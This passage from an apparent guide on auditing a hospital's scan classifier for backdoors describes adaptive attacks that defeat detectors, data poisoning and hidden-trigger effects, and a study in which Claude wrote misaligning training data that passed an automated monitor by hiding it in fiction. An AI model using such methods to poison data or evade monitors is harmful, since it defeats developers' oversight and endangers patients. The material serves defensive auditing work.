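How much this matters depends on how often the attacker can try. An attacker who wants to hide a patient's tumour may have only one scan to work with, so a trigger that works 5 per cent of the time is of little use. But someone attacking a language model can send the same request many times. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, 59 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. For a system that allows repeated attempts, the examiner should lower the threshold and use many more samples.

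Attackers who know the detector are harder to plan for, and they have defeated both HTell and Khilar's method for language models. Pichler and colleagues give a simple illustration with 150 data points in two classes. Their detector checks whether the points, viewed from one direction, are spread out as expected. An attacker who knows the direction can change half of the points so that they look the same from that direction, which moves the classifier's decision boundary without raising an alarm.

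Pichler and colleagues argue that researchers should test a detector against attackers who can adapt to it, because a defence that works only while it stays secret is not reliable. An examiner can make adaptation harder by choosing some of the searches after the vendor has handed over the model, and by keeping their random settings private. But a detection rate measured against attackers who ignored the detector is weak evidence of how it would perform against attackers who studied it, and a report should not present it as strong evidence.

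### Whether the training data would settle it

Access to the training data would help a reviewer find crude poisoning, such as mislabelled images of stop signs with stickers, but not tampering with the finished weights. In Goldwasser and colleagues' open-weights result, the training data has not been tampered with at all. Repeating the training could confirm that the data produced the model, provided the check also covers the random numbers used in training.

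Poisoned data can also look harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a team at Anthropic asked Claude for training examples that would make a small experimental model *misaligned*, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The data had to pass an automated monitor similar to those the company uses to screen real training data. Claude succeeded after repeated practice against the monitor, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

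The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker. Few outsiders could practise against a company's own monitor, and that monitor is only one of several defences. The attack also aimed for general misbehaviour rather than a backdoor with a trigger. But the experiment still shows that passing a screen is weak evidence when someone has written the data to pass it.

Sometimes the text contains nothing for a reviewer to find. Research from a fellowship programme at Anthropic showed that a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on number sequences written by another model with that preference. This works only if both models share a base model.

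Even a test of what the data teaches can mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no other prompts. Longer training on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

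Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model has no reason to link German to the name. The ordinary lists contain the task without the name or the influence of German, which leaves the name as the best explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, where L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

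L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and q at 1, adding the 100,000 clean lists raises L from 3 to 76 per cent. The formula does not explain why one of the models learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

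The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. Under that instruction, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When they replaced 80 per cent of the examples with honest ones under an ordinary instruction, the rate under the grading-script instruction rose to 15.7 per cent, while the rate under the ordinary instruction stayed at about 4 per cent.

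Their experiment with handwritten digits is closest to the hospital's case. The team put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all "7", and trained a classifier on these and correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch made the classifier label only 9.8 per cent of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. That share rose to 60.5 per cent after the team added 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4.

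Suppose a vendor collects scans from several hospitals and checks each batch by training a trial model on it. A batch could pass this check and still help create a backdoor in the final product. However, the patch nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean pictures, so a check that included those digits would have caught it. The language models were also small, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones. But a vendor's training set is likely to contain many close matches, because most of its data is for the same task.

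The hospital should therefore ask for the training data if available, but test the finished model either way, because only the finished model reflects the whole mixture of data and any later changes to the weights.

### How to word a clean finding

A clean result from any of these tests shows only that a particular search of a particular file found nothing, not that the model is clean. The written finding should describe the search in enough detail for the hospital to judge what it would have missed. It should also include the file's hash, because the result does not carry over to the vendor's next update.

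The statement should list the kinds of trigger the examiner searched for, with their size limits and target classes, and describe the examiner's access to the model. It should give the number of samples in each class, since "60 scans" could include very few suspicious ones.

Error rates published for traffic-sign models may not apply to chest scans. Rather than copy them, the examiner should plant backdoors in similar classifiers, run the same search with the same settings, and report how many the search found. The detection rate matters most for a clean result, but the search also must not flag clean models. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models.

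For a sealed classifier that returns probabilities, the finding might read as follows, with invented numbers:

The examiner searched the chest-scan classifier whose SHA-256 hash appears on the cover of this report for three kinds of backdoor trigger and found none: patches of up to 5 per cent of the scan, faint patterns across the whole scan, and warping. The search looked for triggers that change "suspicious" to "normal" and the reverse, using 28 suspicious and 32 normal scans from the hospital's own patients. The examiner could submit scans and read the probability of each class, but had no access to the weights or training data. To measure the error rates, the examiner trained 30 similar classifiers with backdoors, ten for each kind of trigger, and 30 without, then ran the same search on them. Every planted trigger worked on at least 95 per cent of scans. The search found 27 of the 30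 backdoors and flagged none of the clean classifiers. At 95 per cent confidence, it detects at least 76 per cent of backdoors like these and wrongly flags at most 10 per cent of clean classifiers. These rates do not apply to other kinds of trigger, to triggers that work less often, or to backdoors designed to evade this search. The examiner did not test whether anyone had altered the scans sent to the classifier.
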